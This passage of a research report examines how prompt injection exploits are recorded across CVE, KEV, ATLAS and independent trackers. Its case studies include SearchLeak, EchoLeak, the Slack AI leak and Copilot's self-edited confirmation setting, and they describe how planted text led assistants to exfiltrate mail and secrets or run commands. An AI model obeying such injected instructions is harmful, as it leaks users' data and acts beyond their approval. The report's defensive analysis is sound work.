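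Vendors and researchers can also disagree about whether an injection is a flaw. If the vendor decides that it is, other CNAs should accept that. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, the rules favour assigning a number, and the record can then be tagged "disputed". At its meeting on 1 October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed how to handle permanently disputed records. The program's AI working group also presented a draft guide to when AI flaws, including prompt injections, should get numbers. The group stressed that most of the problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. It had begun work in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran.

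### Microsoft's threshold for a vulnerability

Microsoft is the CNA for its own products, so its definition of a vulnerability largely determines which injections into Copilot get a CVE number. In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* said that getting text into a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability". The injected text also had to be able to change the model's behaviour substantially, for instance by making it do a completely different task. Microsoft excluded cases in which only the attacker would see the manipulated response, and rated cases more severely if other users would see it.

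Microsoft's table of severity ratings, as it stood in November 2024, has a stricter test that requires the unintended output to have "a specific security impact". An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click at least once. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately. A Microsoft guide to AI flaws by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) still referred readers to this classification in March 2026.

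The 2023 rule would probably have covered the hotel page whose hidden text adds a phishing link to a summary, because the attacker changed what another person saw. On a literal reading of the later table, it is a content issue, even though the user could lose her password. Zenity's demonstration that an email could make Copilot present the attacker's bank details is a similar borderline case. Microsoft's position is defensible, since the CVE rules also require a security impact and not every odd answer needs a CVE number. But a collector who relied on Microsoft's CVEs could miss injections meant to deceive the user.

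### CVE-2026-42824 in Microsoft 365 Copilot

According to Lutra Security's copy of the CVE record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2026-42824 on 30 April 2026 and published the record on 4 June. Eleven days later, Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, explained it in *SearchLeak* (2026).

The attack begins with a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft domain. Copilot treats the search term in the link as instructions, so an attacker can have it look through the victim's mail and put what it finds into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot finished its answer, and by then the browser had already tried to load the image. The page's security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing.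 Bing's image search, which runs on Microsoft's servers, would then fetch the attacker's address with the stolen text in it.

| | Microsoft's record | Varonis's post |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Command injection (class CWE-77) | Prompt injection combined with two older kinds of web flaw |
| What the victim does | Some interaction | Clicks one link |
| What leaks | Information | Emails, security codes, meeting details and company files |
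| Severity | Critical, with a score of 6.5 out of 10 | Critical, citing Microsoft |
| Remedy | Microsoft has fixed it; customers need do nothing | Microsoft has fixed it; Varonis suggests further precautions |
| Use by attackers | "Exploited: No" | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw in one sentence, which contains neither "prompt" nor "AI". Microsoft gives transparency as the purpose of the CVE, since customers have nothing to install. Publishing the record is better than publishing nothing, but it is hard to use without the researcher's post. Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces another record, CVE-2026-42827, with the same title and description. Microsoft had already used the title for a third flaw, CVE-2026-26129, on 7 May. The CVE rules recommend enough detail to distinguish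 a flaw from similar ones, but a reader couldn't tell from these records alone which one was SearchLeak. Varonis identifies it by citing the CVE number.

Under Microsoft's severity table, SearchLeak would be Important because it needs a click, but Microsoft rated it Critical. The company describes the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain the difference. Anyone compiling a dataset should copy the rating Microsoft gave rather than work one out from the table.

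Microsoft marked the flaw "Exploited: No" on 4 June and had not revised the record by 4 September. It had also marked the flaw as not publicly disclosed, which stopped being true when Varonis published its post. CISA's assessment, in Exploit Intel's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, lists exploitation as "none". CISA has a separate label for a public proof of concept, so it probably made this assessment before that post and didn't update it.

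The case therefore counts as demonstrated. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) could mislead a collector because it states that the flaw allowed attackers to steal data. An attacker could have done so, but none of these sources contains evidence that one did.

SearchLeak is also hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. The attacker's instructions arrive through a link as if the victim had entered them in the search box, rather than being typed into Copilot by the attacker or found by Copilot in a document. This is still prompt injection because Copilot follows the attacker instead of its user, but a dataset that allows only "direct" and "indirect" would need a rule for such links.

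Microsoft assigned one CVE number to the three weaknesses Varonis found. CNAs should assign separate numbers to flaws that the vendor can fix independently, but one number to a set of conditions that cause a flaw only in combination. Varonis reports that the attack needed all three weaknesses, which supports a single number. Someone could still argue for more, since Microsoft could presumably have fixed the Bing weakness without changing Copilot.

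### Searching for injection CVEs

A search for "prompt injection" would miss Microsoft's record of SearchLeak. Another way is to search by weakness class. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of the kinds of mistake that cause flaws, has had a class for language model prompts, CWE-1427, since version 4.16. GCVE's page of CVE records in that class, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, listed 19 records on 15 October 2026.

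The four records on the page with the highest numbers show how differently CNAs write about the same class:

- GitLab numbered a flaw in its own product that let a user insert content into an AI agent's instructions. One of its employees had found it.
- Amazon numbered a way to make a tool for its Strands agents run code without asking a human for approval.
- The security company VulnCheck numbered a flaw in MoviePilot, in which hostile web pages or torrent data could make an agent run commands. The title calls it command injection.
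- VulnCheck also numbered a flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents. An attacker could poison its custom instructions and make a connected agent steal credentials or delete files.

Of the four records, only the Context7 one contains the phrase "prompt injection", so a search for that phrase would miss the other three. GitLab used the phrase in another record, CVE-2024-3303, which describes how prompt injection could leak a private issue. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces that record.

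Searching by class also misses records. Microsoft put SearchLeak under CWE-77, the older class for command injection, and the GPT Academic record that AVID copied is under CWE-94. Even a careful CNA may avoid CWE-1427, because the official guidance, which CIRCL also reproduces, suggests that a different class may be right for indirect injection or jailbreaking. VulnCheck still used CWE-1427 for MoviePilot, where instructions hidden on web pages are a clear case of indirect injection.

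The class can also be too broad. Amazon's flaw involves a crafted prompt, but the approval step failed because one tool passed along a setting that turned approval off. Whether the flaw belongs in a list of prompt injections depends on whether the list classifies flaws by the attacker's route or by the programmer's mistake.

Published counts differ widely because they measure different things. *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (Jordan, 2025) counts CVEs in AI frameworks and products built with them, and contrasts its small totals with a much larger one from the security company Wallarm. Maugeri used AI agents to sort CVEs into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving attacks on AI itself.

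| Count | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | CVE records in class CWE-1427 (GCVE) | Up to 15 October 2026 |
| 4 | Jordan's AI-specific CVEs, all prompt injections | 2024 |
| 3 | Prompt injections among Jordan's 13 AI-specific CVEs | Part of 2025 |
| Over 400 | AI-related flaws, by Wallarm's broad definition | 2024 |
| About 2,000 | AI-related CVEs, or 1.57% of those Maugeri examined | 2021–2025 |

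Jordan's count for 2024 is too low because his list omits CVE-2024-5184, the email assistant flaw that OWASP uses in one of its scenarios. Wallarm's figure is too broad for this purpose because, according to Jordan, it includes almost anything connected with an API. Maugeri attributes about two thirds of the AI-related CVEs to traditional flaws. That would leave roughly 670 records, but they would cover every kind of attack on AI, and the figure depends on automated sorting of very short descriptions.

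The 19 records in CWE-1427 are the best starting point, because anyone can repeat the search and read every result. The number of prompt injection CVEs is almost certainly higher, since the class misses cases such as SearchLeak and GPT Academic. A collector would do better to combine the class search with several keyword searches and CVE numbers from researchers' posts, then read each record and its references.

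None of these searches shows a reliable trend over time either. The year in a CVE number can be the year of reservation, disclosure or publication. GitLab, for example, published CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025. The Context7 flaw became public on 5 March 2026, but VulnCheck didn't publish the CVE record for it until 18 August. The totals may also rise as AI systems find more flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is meant to handle more discoveries by AI companies than the existing process was designed for.

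### The test for known exploitation

CISA adds a flaw to KEV if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, such as a vendor update, and there is reliable evidence of active exploitation. A researcher's proof of concept doesn't count as active exploitation. CISA counts real attackers' attempts even if they fail, so a KEV entry could be either "attempted" or "exploited" on the four-grade scale.

There is no sign of a KEV entry for SearchLeak. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) wrote in June 2026 that a listing had not been confirmed, and Microsoft's record and CISA's assessment also suggest there is none. Between 19 August and 14 October 2026, CISA assessed three of the four recent records in CWE-1427 and listed exploitation as "none" for each. It gave the same label to GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 and "poc" to the GPT Academic flaw. None of the six flaws therefore had the evidence of active exploitation that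 KEV requires when CISA assessed them.

Six flaws are too few to rule out a KEV entry for some other flaw that attackers exploited through prompt injection. Searching KEV for "prompt injection" could miss such an entry, because its description might be as terse as Microsoft's description of SearchLeak. A proper check would compare each entry for an AI product, or for ordinary software with a built-in AI assistant, against the original advisory and any research behind it.

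Even if that check found nothing, attackers could still be using prompt injection successfully. The theft through a Morse code message had a real victim, but such an event can't enter KEV unless a CNA first assigns a CVE ID to a flaw in a product. KEV also requires a remedy, which suits installed software better than hosted services. If attackers had exploited SearchLeak and Microsoft had then fixed its servers, CISA would have had no update to tell anyone to install.

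Evidence of exploitation may also be hard to get. In SearchLeak, the victim opened a genuine Microsoft address, and her browser sent the stolen text to Bing, whose servers then contacted the attacker. Her employer's security team might have noticed an unusually long search link if it had been looking for one, but only Microsoft and the attacker would have had a record of Bing contacting the attacker.

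## Researchers' blogs and the trackers compiled from them

As with SearchLeak, the catalog record of a prompt injection often contains much less than the researcher's own post. A collector could start with the posts instead, but counting them has the same problems as counting ATLAS cases, and some new ones, because researchers write posts to warn users, pressure vendors or promote a company.

### What a record leaves out

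Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, supplied five of the 13 indirect injection cases in ATLAS, and its posts have a fairly consistent format. *GitHub Copilot*, published on 12 August 2025, is a good example. Rehberger ran Copilot, a coding assistant, in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, and found that it could write to files in the project folder without the developer's approval. One of those files stores the editor's settings, including an experimental one that turns off all requests for confirmation. An attacker could plant instructions in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue, and when Copilot read them, it would change that setting and then run the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. In Rehberger's demonstration, it opened the calculator.

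The flaw is CVE-2025-53773, so readers can compare his post with MITRE's CVE record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

| | Rehberger's post | CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Prompt injection, and an assistant that can change its own settings | Command injection (class CWE-77) |
| Product | GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Visual Studio 2022 |
| Versions | Not given | 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 |
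| What the developer does | Uses the chat box on a file containing the instructions | Some interaction |
| Limits | A variant with invisible text is unreliable, and some models aren't vulnerable to it | Not given |
| Report to Microsoft | 29 June 2025 | Not given, but Microsoft reserved the number on 9 July |
| Fix | Microsoft's August 2025 updates | Version 17.14.12 |
| Microsoft's reply | It reproduced the attack, and later said it was already tracking the issue | Not given |
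| Other finders | Two | Not given |
| Severity | No score | 7.8 out of 10 (high) |

The record is better on versions and severity, which a company needs when deciding what to update first. But it names Visual Studio, while Rehberger's post names VS Code, which is a separate program. Someone who copied the product from the record would file the attack under a program that the post doesn't mention.

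The record's evidence fields are also misleading. By the early hours of 13 August, the record linked to Rehberger's post. That afternoon, CISA labeled exploitation "none" rather than "poc" (proof of concept). Microsoft marked exploit code as unproven in its severity data and kept that marking when it revised its part of the record in February 2026. Someone judging the flaw by these fields alone would conclude that nobody had shown a working attack, although Rehberger had published videos of it on Windows and macOS.

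Trackers can also easily lose the conditions under which an attack works. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, lets developers choose between models. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that some models reliably obeyed instructions written in invisible characters. Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to receive the characters but not to understand them as instructions. A record that listed Windsurf as affected without naming the models would be wrong for a developer who used SWE-1, though it could become right if that model improved.

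Two security companies found other conditions that matter to Windsurf's users. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a project's README file that made the agent send a secret key to an outside address, even with automatic execution turned off. For a similar leak, Tenable (2025) says the victim has to open the project folder, confirm that she trusts its authors, and ask Windsurf for help getting started. Most developers would do the same with any new project, though the question about trust gives a careful one a chance to stop.

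Posts also record how vendors respond. According to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, Rehberger reported his findings on 30 May 2025. Windsurf acknowledged them a few days later but answered none of his further questions. HiddenLayer reported its finding on 1 August, still had no response on 18 September, and published on 17 October. CVE records have no required field for vendor responses, so a vendor that ignores reports looks the same in the catalog as one that never received any.

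### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger published the Copilot post as part of a series. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) announced more than 20 posts for August 2025, mainly about coding agents, and Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists the 29 he completed. Four are about Windsurf, and Amp, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer have three each, so these five products account for 16 of the 29 posts.

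Searching the series for titles containing "prompt injection" would miss about half of the posts, including the Copilot one, since only 14 of the 29 titles in the wrap-up contain the phrase. Searching by CVE number would probably miss more. The wrap-up gives CVE numbers for the Copilot post and one on Claude Code. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), which summarizes the first 15 posts, adds one for Cursor. Some of the other posts may have CVE numbers that are missing from both lists.

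A post is also an awkward unit to count. One of the three Devin posts describes several ways to leak a developer's secrets, but all three start from the same weakness, Devin's lack of protection against injected commands. The post on Anthropic's file server concerns a faulty check on folder names, an ordinary programming mistake that a strict dataset of prompt injections might leave out. The last post, on AgentHopper, demonstrates a self-spreading AI virus that Rehberger built as a research project.

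An anonymous tracker instead files the whole series as one entry, *Month of AI Bugs (August 2025)*. Its summary refers to successful attacks on every frontier model and every major agentic development kit, but the 29 posts, mostly about coding tools, don't support so broad a claim. The same month of work can therefore add one, 29 or some larger number to a total, depending on the unit counted.

The series is more informative about fixes. Rehberger writes that many vendors fixed their flaws quickly, some within days, while others ignored his reports for months. Willison found an "alarming number" of cases in which the vendor had not fixed the flaw after 90 or 120 days. He thinks fixing most of these flaws would have made the tools much less useful. If he is right, carelessness alone doesn't explain the unfixed flaws, because a coding agent needs to run commands and read outside text to do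 its job.

### How researchers choose what to publish

Rehberger chose popular products and concentrated on coding agents, so the series can't show whether those agents are more vulnerable than, say, customer service bots. He also wanted each post to "bring something new to the table", so an assistant with a familiar flaw was less likely to get a post than the first one found with it. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the series' website, he also wanted to expose unresponsive vendors, which may have made flaws in their products more likely to appear.

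Money and time also affect what researchers test. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin and many evenings and weekends on the series. An expensive business product with no public trial would be harder for an independent researcher to test, even if its defences were weak.

Researchers mostly don't publish failed attempts. Rehberger reports that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities, which is the series' most useful claim for judging how common the problem is. That claim is about products, though, and readers don't learn how many injections failed on each product before one worked. A video of a successful run doesn't show the success rate either. A rare exception is his remark that SWE-1 couldn't follow invisible instructions, which appears in a post about other models that did.

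Outsiders can seldom repeat a published attack either. The published text stops working once the vendor fixes the flaw, and the vendor of a hosted product can change the model or its filters without telling anyone. Readers usually have to rely on the vendor's confirmation or on another team finding the same flaw. They have both for the Copilot flaw. Microsoft reproduced it, and Rehberger credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk with discovering it in parallel.

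Rehberger, Tenable and HiddenLayer all reported that injected text could make Windsurf leak a developer's data, and they contacted the company within nine weeks of one another. Their agreement doesn't confirm every step of each attack, but it makes a fluke very unlikely.

### Willison's tags as an index

Willison has built a useful index to other people's disclosures by tagging his blog posts. He had 163 posts under "prompt-injection" in June 2026. In July, he had 45 under "exfiltration-attacks", a narrower tag for injections that send private information to an attacker.

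The 11 newest of those 45 posts go back to 9 August 2025. Eight describe attacks that other people had demonstrated, such as PromptArmor's theft of files through Claude Cowork. One summarizes Rehberger's series. The other two, a comment on an article in *The Economist* and a discussion of the safeguards in a new Claude feature, contain no new attack. The number of posts under the tag doesn't match the number of attacks, because some posts contain none and one contains 15.

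The posts are most useful for the vendors' replies, which Willison often includes:

- Superhuman, whose email assistant could leak dozens of a user's messages, treated the report as urgent and released a fix.
- Cursor called a theft of secrets through a Jira ticket a known issue, and advised users to be careful about which outside tools they connect.
- Google listed data theft through its Antigravity code editor as a known issue, so it would not pay a bounty for new reports, though it was working on a fix.
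- Anthropic declined to pay for an attack that extracted a Claude user's name, home city and employer, because it claimed to have found the hole already. It then closed it.

A collector can learn from these replies whether a vendor disputed an attack, accepted the risk or fixed the product. Willison also says when he doesn't know. After the browser company Brave described injections against two rival AI browsers, he wrote that it wasn't clear whether either vendor had fixed the problem.

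His index has no inclusion rule beyond his own interest, and no fields for product, report date or grade of evidence. If he spends a month on something else, the index has a gap. It works best as a list of leads that the collector has to trace back to the original posts.

### Three compilations with different rules

Trackers and research datasets could save the collector this work. The largest one covered here is genai-incidents, which the GitHub user emmanuelgjr publishes. Its documentation on PyPI, the Python package registry, is titled *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* and sets out its rules. PointGuard AI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, publishes the *AI Security Incident Tracker*. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper, compiles a much smaller set of attacks.

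| | What gets in | Size | What one record stands for | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genai-incidents | Real attacks, published flaws, credible demonstrations and reproducible red-team findings | 7,725 records in June 2026 | An event, a flaw, a demonstration or a type of test | Scripts import new data, and anyone can propose an entry |
| PointGuard's tracker | Documented incidents and demonstrated flaws | 100 entries on display in October 2026 | An event, a study, or one or more flaws | The company adds entries and accepts suggestions |
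| Promptware dataset | "Prominent" studies and incidents | 36 attacks | A published attack | Fixed when the paper came out |

### What genai-incidents calls an incident

A record in genai-incidents must meet at least one of the four tests in the table and include a working link to a source. The dataset leaves out harms that involve only bias or fairness. These rules are clearer than those MITRE has published for ATLAS cases, but they are so broad that a theft, an unexploited flaw and a laboratory demonstration would all qualify as incidents.

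The maintainer's scripts import material from most of the catalogs covered so far, including ATLAS, the AI Incident Database, AVID, OWASP's round-ups and CVE data. They also import findings from researchers' blogs, including Rehberger's. The dataset also has one entry for every probe in garak, the scanner behind most of AVID's recent reports, and one for every plugin or attack strategy in promptfoo, another testing tool. A probe doesn't record an event or identify a vulnerable product.

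*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), the dataset's 3 June announcement, gives a total of 7,725 records. Fewer than 2,500 of them could have come from the catalogs with the best descriptions, even if the dataset included every case in ATLAS, every incident in the AI Incident Database and every 2026 report in AVID as of mid-2026. Much of the rest probably came from software flaw databases, which the maintainer searches with 56 keywords, and from other large collections of AI harms, such as the OECD's. Most of these records are unlikely to concern prompt injection.

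Users can filter the records in several ways, including by quality tier. According to *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, the tier ("curated", "reviewed" or "auto") shows how thoroughly somebody has checked a record. The announcement doesn't give the share of records in each tier, an important omission for a dataset built largely by scripts. The tier field is in the Hugging Face copy but not in the schema summary for version 2.0.0 of the Python package.

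The announcement also includes sample code for finding "prompt injection incidents", which selects every record labeled LLM01. This would return too many records, because OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes jailbreaks. When the scripts find that two sources describe the same thing, they merge the records and keep the higher severity rating and every label from both, so if one source wrongly applied LLM01, the label stays even if the other source correctly left it out.

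A better filter would combine the dataset's separate attack vector field, which includes the value "prompt-injection", with its category field, which separates real-world events from research, red-team findings and disclosed flaws. The categories still need checking, because one of them is "policy" and a policy document doesn't obviously meet any of the four tests for an incident.

Anyone planning to use the filtered records should draw a random sample from each tier and open the sources. Ten records per tier would be too few, because if four of them were real prompt injections, the 95% interval for the true share would run from 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 50%. Checking 100 records per tier, or 300 in all, would take days, but it is much less work than checking 7,725.

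### PointGuard's tracker and its severity score

PointGuard AI launched its tracker in February 2026, announcing that it had documented nearly 80 significant incidents from 2025 and 2026 and that more than half had occurred in the first 90 days of 2026 (PointGuard AI, 2026). The second claim can't be literally true, because in February the year was at most 59 days old. By October the tracker's page showed exactly 100 entries, the oldest from 28 January, so it probably displays only the latest 100.

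Each entry on the page has a date, a one-sentence summary, a sentence on impact and a score. Some entries did not involve an injection, such as the accidental release of Claude Code's source code and an unprotected database that exposed 187,714 email addresses. Of the 100 summaries, 15 mention prompt injection. At least 11 others, including SearchLeak's, describe hostile text steering an assistant without using the term.

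Nearly all of the 15 are demonstrations or newly disclosed flaws. The exception is Hades, a campaign of malicious software packages containing injections meant to mislead AI tools that analyse malware. Real attackers were evidently behind it, but PointGuard's summary doesn't establish that the injections fooled any tool, so a cautious grade would be "attempted". The tracker also includes the tampered Cline release. Its summary attributes the release to a compromised publishing token, as OSV's advisory does, and doesn't mention an injection.

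In its entry on the Instagram accounts stolen through Meta's support chatbot, PointGuard also reports that up to 20,225 accounts were affected and that the chatbot linked attackers' email addresses to them without verifying ownership. This suggests that the attackers may have gained access simply by asking, without a prompt injection.

PointGuard scores each entry from 0 to 10 on its own AI Security Severity Index, which combines weighted factors including criticality, exploitability and business impact. The scores are hard to use as evidence of harm. Two flaws in Cursor that could turn an injection into code execution scored higher (8.2) than the takeover of thousands of Instagram accounts (7.7). PointGuard's scores also aren't comparable with CVSS scores. It gave 6.0 to a flaw in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, and 7.3 to SearchLeak, which Microsoft scored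 at 6.5.

All 100 scores fall between 5.2 and 9.1, possibly because PointGuard tracks only serious cases. The narrow range makes it harder for users to tell a laboratory result from a disaster. PointGuard also has a commercial reason to present AI security as urgent. Its entries may still be accurate, and it names credible kinds of sources, but a collector should treat the scores as the company's opinion and take the facts from the original disclosures.

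### The promptware dataset

Brodt and colleagues argue that many prompt injections have developed into something closer to malware, which they call promptware. They divide these attacks into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its restrictions, usually through a jailbreak.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model looks for data and tools it can use.
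4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new orders.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, programs or users.
7. Action on objective: the attack does its damage, for instance by stealing data.

The dataset has 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The paper gives three counts of how many reached at least four stages. The abstract gives "at least twenty-one", the introduction gives at least 15, and the summary table adds up to 22. Counting the stages of each attack in the detailed table also gives 22. Fifteen is the number from 2025 and January 2026 alone. Anyone who describes this as a dataset of 21 multi-stage attacks is repeating the abstract's figure.

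Brodt and colleagues call the 36 attacks prominent but don't explain how they searched for them or what they rejected. Twelve are Rehberger's. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote three of the studies in the dataset. The attacks in all three reached five stages, the highest number in the set, and only six other attacks got that far. This isn't improper, since the idea of promptware partly grew out of those studies, but someone with no connection to them should check the coding.

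The paper explains its coding in detail for two attacks. In one, an attacker sends a Google Assistant user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. The paper codes this attack as five stages, which is reasonable. The invitation provides initial access, and persuading the model to adopt a new role counts as privilege escalation. The instructions persist because the assistant rereads them whenever the user asks about her calendar. Opening the Zoom app on her device counts as lateral movement, and streaming video of her is the objective.

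Other decisions are easier to dispute. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack partly because the malicious email stays in the victim's mailbox, where Copilot can retrieve it again. A poisoned web page also stays in place, but the 2023 web page attacks on Bing Chat aren't counted as persistent. If leaving text in a stored email or document didn't count as persistence, the number of attacks with at least four stages would fall from 22 to 17. EchoLeak's entry for privilege escalation refers to Copilot automatically mixing retrieved content, which isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages aren't always sharp and offer the scheme as an aid to thinking.

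They also conclude that attacks have become more complex over time.

| Period | Attacks | At least four stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 4.0 |

Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figures are based on three attacks. The later increase is so small that coding three attacks one stage lower would remove it. The conclusion is still plausible, because assistants have gained memory, tools and access to other programs, all of which an attacker can use. But researchers also have more reason to publish long chains of steps once simple injections are well known, and this dataset can't separate the two explanations.

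Nearly all of the 36 attacks are demonstrations by researchers, although the paper refers to "real-world incidents". The clearest candidate for a real loss is Freysa, an AI agent that somebody persuaded to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency in November 2024. This looks more like a public contest than a theft from someone who hadn't agreed to be attacked, although Brodt and colleagues call it a heist. The press report they cite describes a hacker who "wins" the money, and they note that the first successful attempt was number 482.

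The paper also presents the theft from AIXBT's wallet, which is not among the 36, as an example of what promptware can do. However, the title of one article it cites attributes the theft to unauthorized access to the bot's dashboard.

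## How often the same exploit appears in several catalogs

Several trackers import records from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and CVE data, so a collector who downloads them all will get some exploits many times. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with prompt injection, but tracing two well-documented exploits gives some idea. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE number. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a theft of data through Slack AI. That exploit has no known CVE number, so it is harder to follow from one catalog to the next.

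### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, devised EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) explain how it works. The attacker emails someone whose employer uses Copilot. The email contains instructions for Copilot worded as if meant for the recipient, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When the recipient later asks Copilot about a related subject, it searches her mail and files, retrieves the email with everything else, and follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information and writes it into a web address on the attacker's server.

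Copilot normally removes unsafe links, but it missed links written in a less common format. A user has to click a link, so Aim Labs also had Copilot put the address in an image, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft's security policy blocked images from most outside domains but allowed SharePoint and Teams addresses, and Aim Labs found a way to send the data through those. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

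Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and confirmed the fix to Fortune (2025) when Aim Security published its research in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack, so EchoLeak counts as demonstrated.

MITRE's case study in MITRE ATLAS names Aim Labs as the actor, but the first of its three references, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), is an analysis by other people, written after Aim Security had published the attack. The other two are the CVE record and an article on Cato Networks' website. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the CVE record, and CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* lists the changes to it. The security company Positive Technologies gave the flaw its own number in *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot*. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) linked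 to the research on the day it came out.

| Catalog | Record | Title | Date | Type | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.CS0059 | EchoLeak: Zero-Click Prompt Injection Targeting M365 Copilot for Data Exfiltration | May 2025 | Exercise | Reddy and Gujral, the CVE record, the Cato article |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | The number serves as the title on GCVE | 11 June 2025 | Software flaw | Aim's post, added on 4 August 2025 |
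| KEV | No sign of an entry; CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025 | | | | |
| AI Incident Database | Report 5307 | Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot | 11 June 2025 | Press report | BleepingComputer |
| AI Incident Database | Report 5329 | Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak' | 2025 | Press report | Dark Reading |
| AVID | Unconfirmed | | | | |
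| OWASP round-ups | Unconfirmed; one covers March to June 2025 | | | | |
| Positive Technologies | PT-2025-25212 | Microsoft · M365 Copilot | Fix dated May 2025 | Software flaw | Credits Aim Labs |
| Willison's blog | Entry of 11 June 2025 | Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’ | 11 June 2025 | Link with comment | Aim Labs' research |

EchoLeak is also one of the 36 attacks in the promptware dataset, so it has at least seven records across six collections. Neither of its two report pages in the AI Incident Database lists a parent incident, as expected for an unexploited flaw. If someone exploited the flaw, the many-to-one rule would put both articles under one incident number.

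### PromptArmor's theft of data through Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages, including those in the user's private channels and in public channels she has never joined. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim keeps a secret key in a private channel. The attacker can't read that channel, but he posts a message in a public one, worded to come up when somebody asks about the key. When the victim asks Slack AI for her key, it retrieves both the key and the attacker's message. It follows the instructions in the message and shows her a link that appears to be for logging in again. The link contains the key, and if she clicks it, her browser sends the key to the attacker.

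Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, called the attack "a little hard to follow", which may partly explain why later summaries describe it so differently. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) covers data theft, phishing and Slack's fix for the flaw. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* republishes the ATLAS case, with no linked CVE. AI Era's unsigned tracker has another version, *Slack AI Private-Channel Data Exfiltration via Indirect Prompt Injection*.

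| Catalog | Record | Title | Date | Type | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.CS0035 | Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection | 20 August 2024 | Exercise | PromptArmor |
| CVE | None linked | | | | |
| KEV | Not eligible without a CVE number | | | | |
| AI Incident Database | None found | | | | |
| AVID | Unconfirmed | | | | |
| OWASP round-ups | None; the five listed begin in January 2025 | | | | |
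| OECD's monitor | Entry under the title alone | Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data | 19 August 2024 | Described as a vulnerability | Credits PromptArmor |
| PromptRiskDB | Copy of the ATLAS case | Same as ATLAS | Same as ATLAS | Exercise | ATLAS |
| AI Era | Entry under the title alone | Slack AI Private-Channel Data Exfiltration via Indirect Prompt Injection | August 2024 | Described as a demonstration | Credits PromptArmor |
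| Willison's blog | Entry of 20 August 2024 | Same as ATLAS | 20 August 2024 | Link with comment | PromptArmor |

The Slack case has at least five records in five collections. Combining all these collections without removing duplicates would give 12 records of two exploits. Among the main institutional catalogs, three include EchoLeak (ATLAS, CVE and the AI Incident Database), but only ATLAS definitely includes the Slack case.

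### Why one exploit has several records

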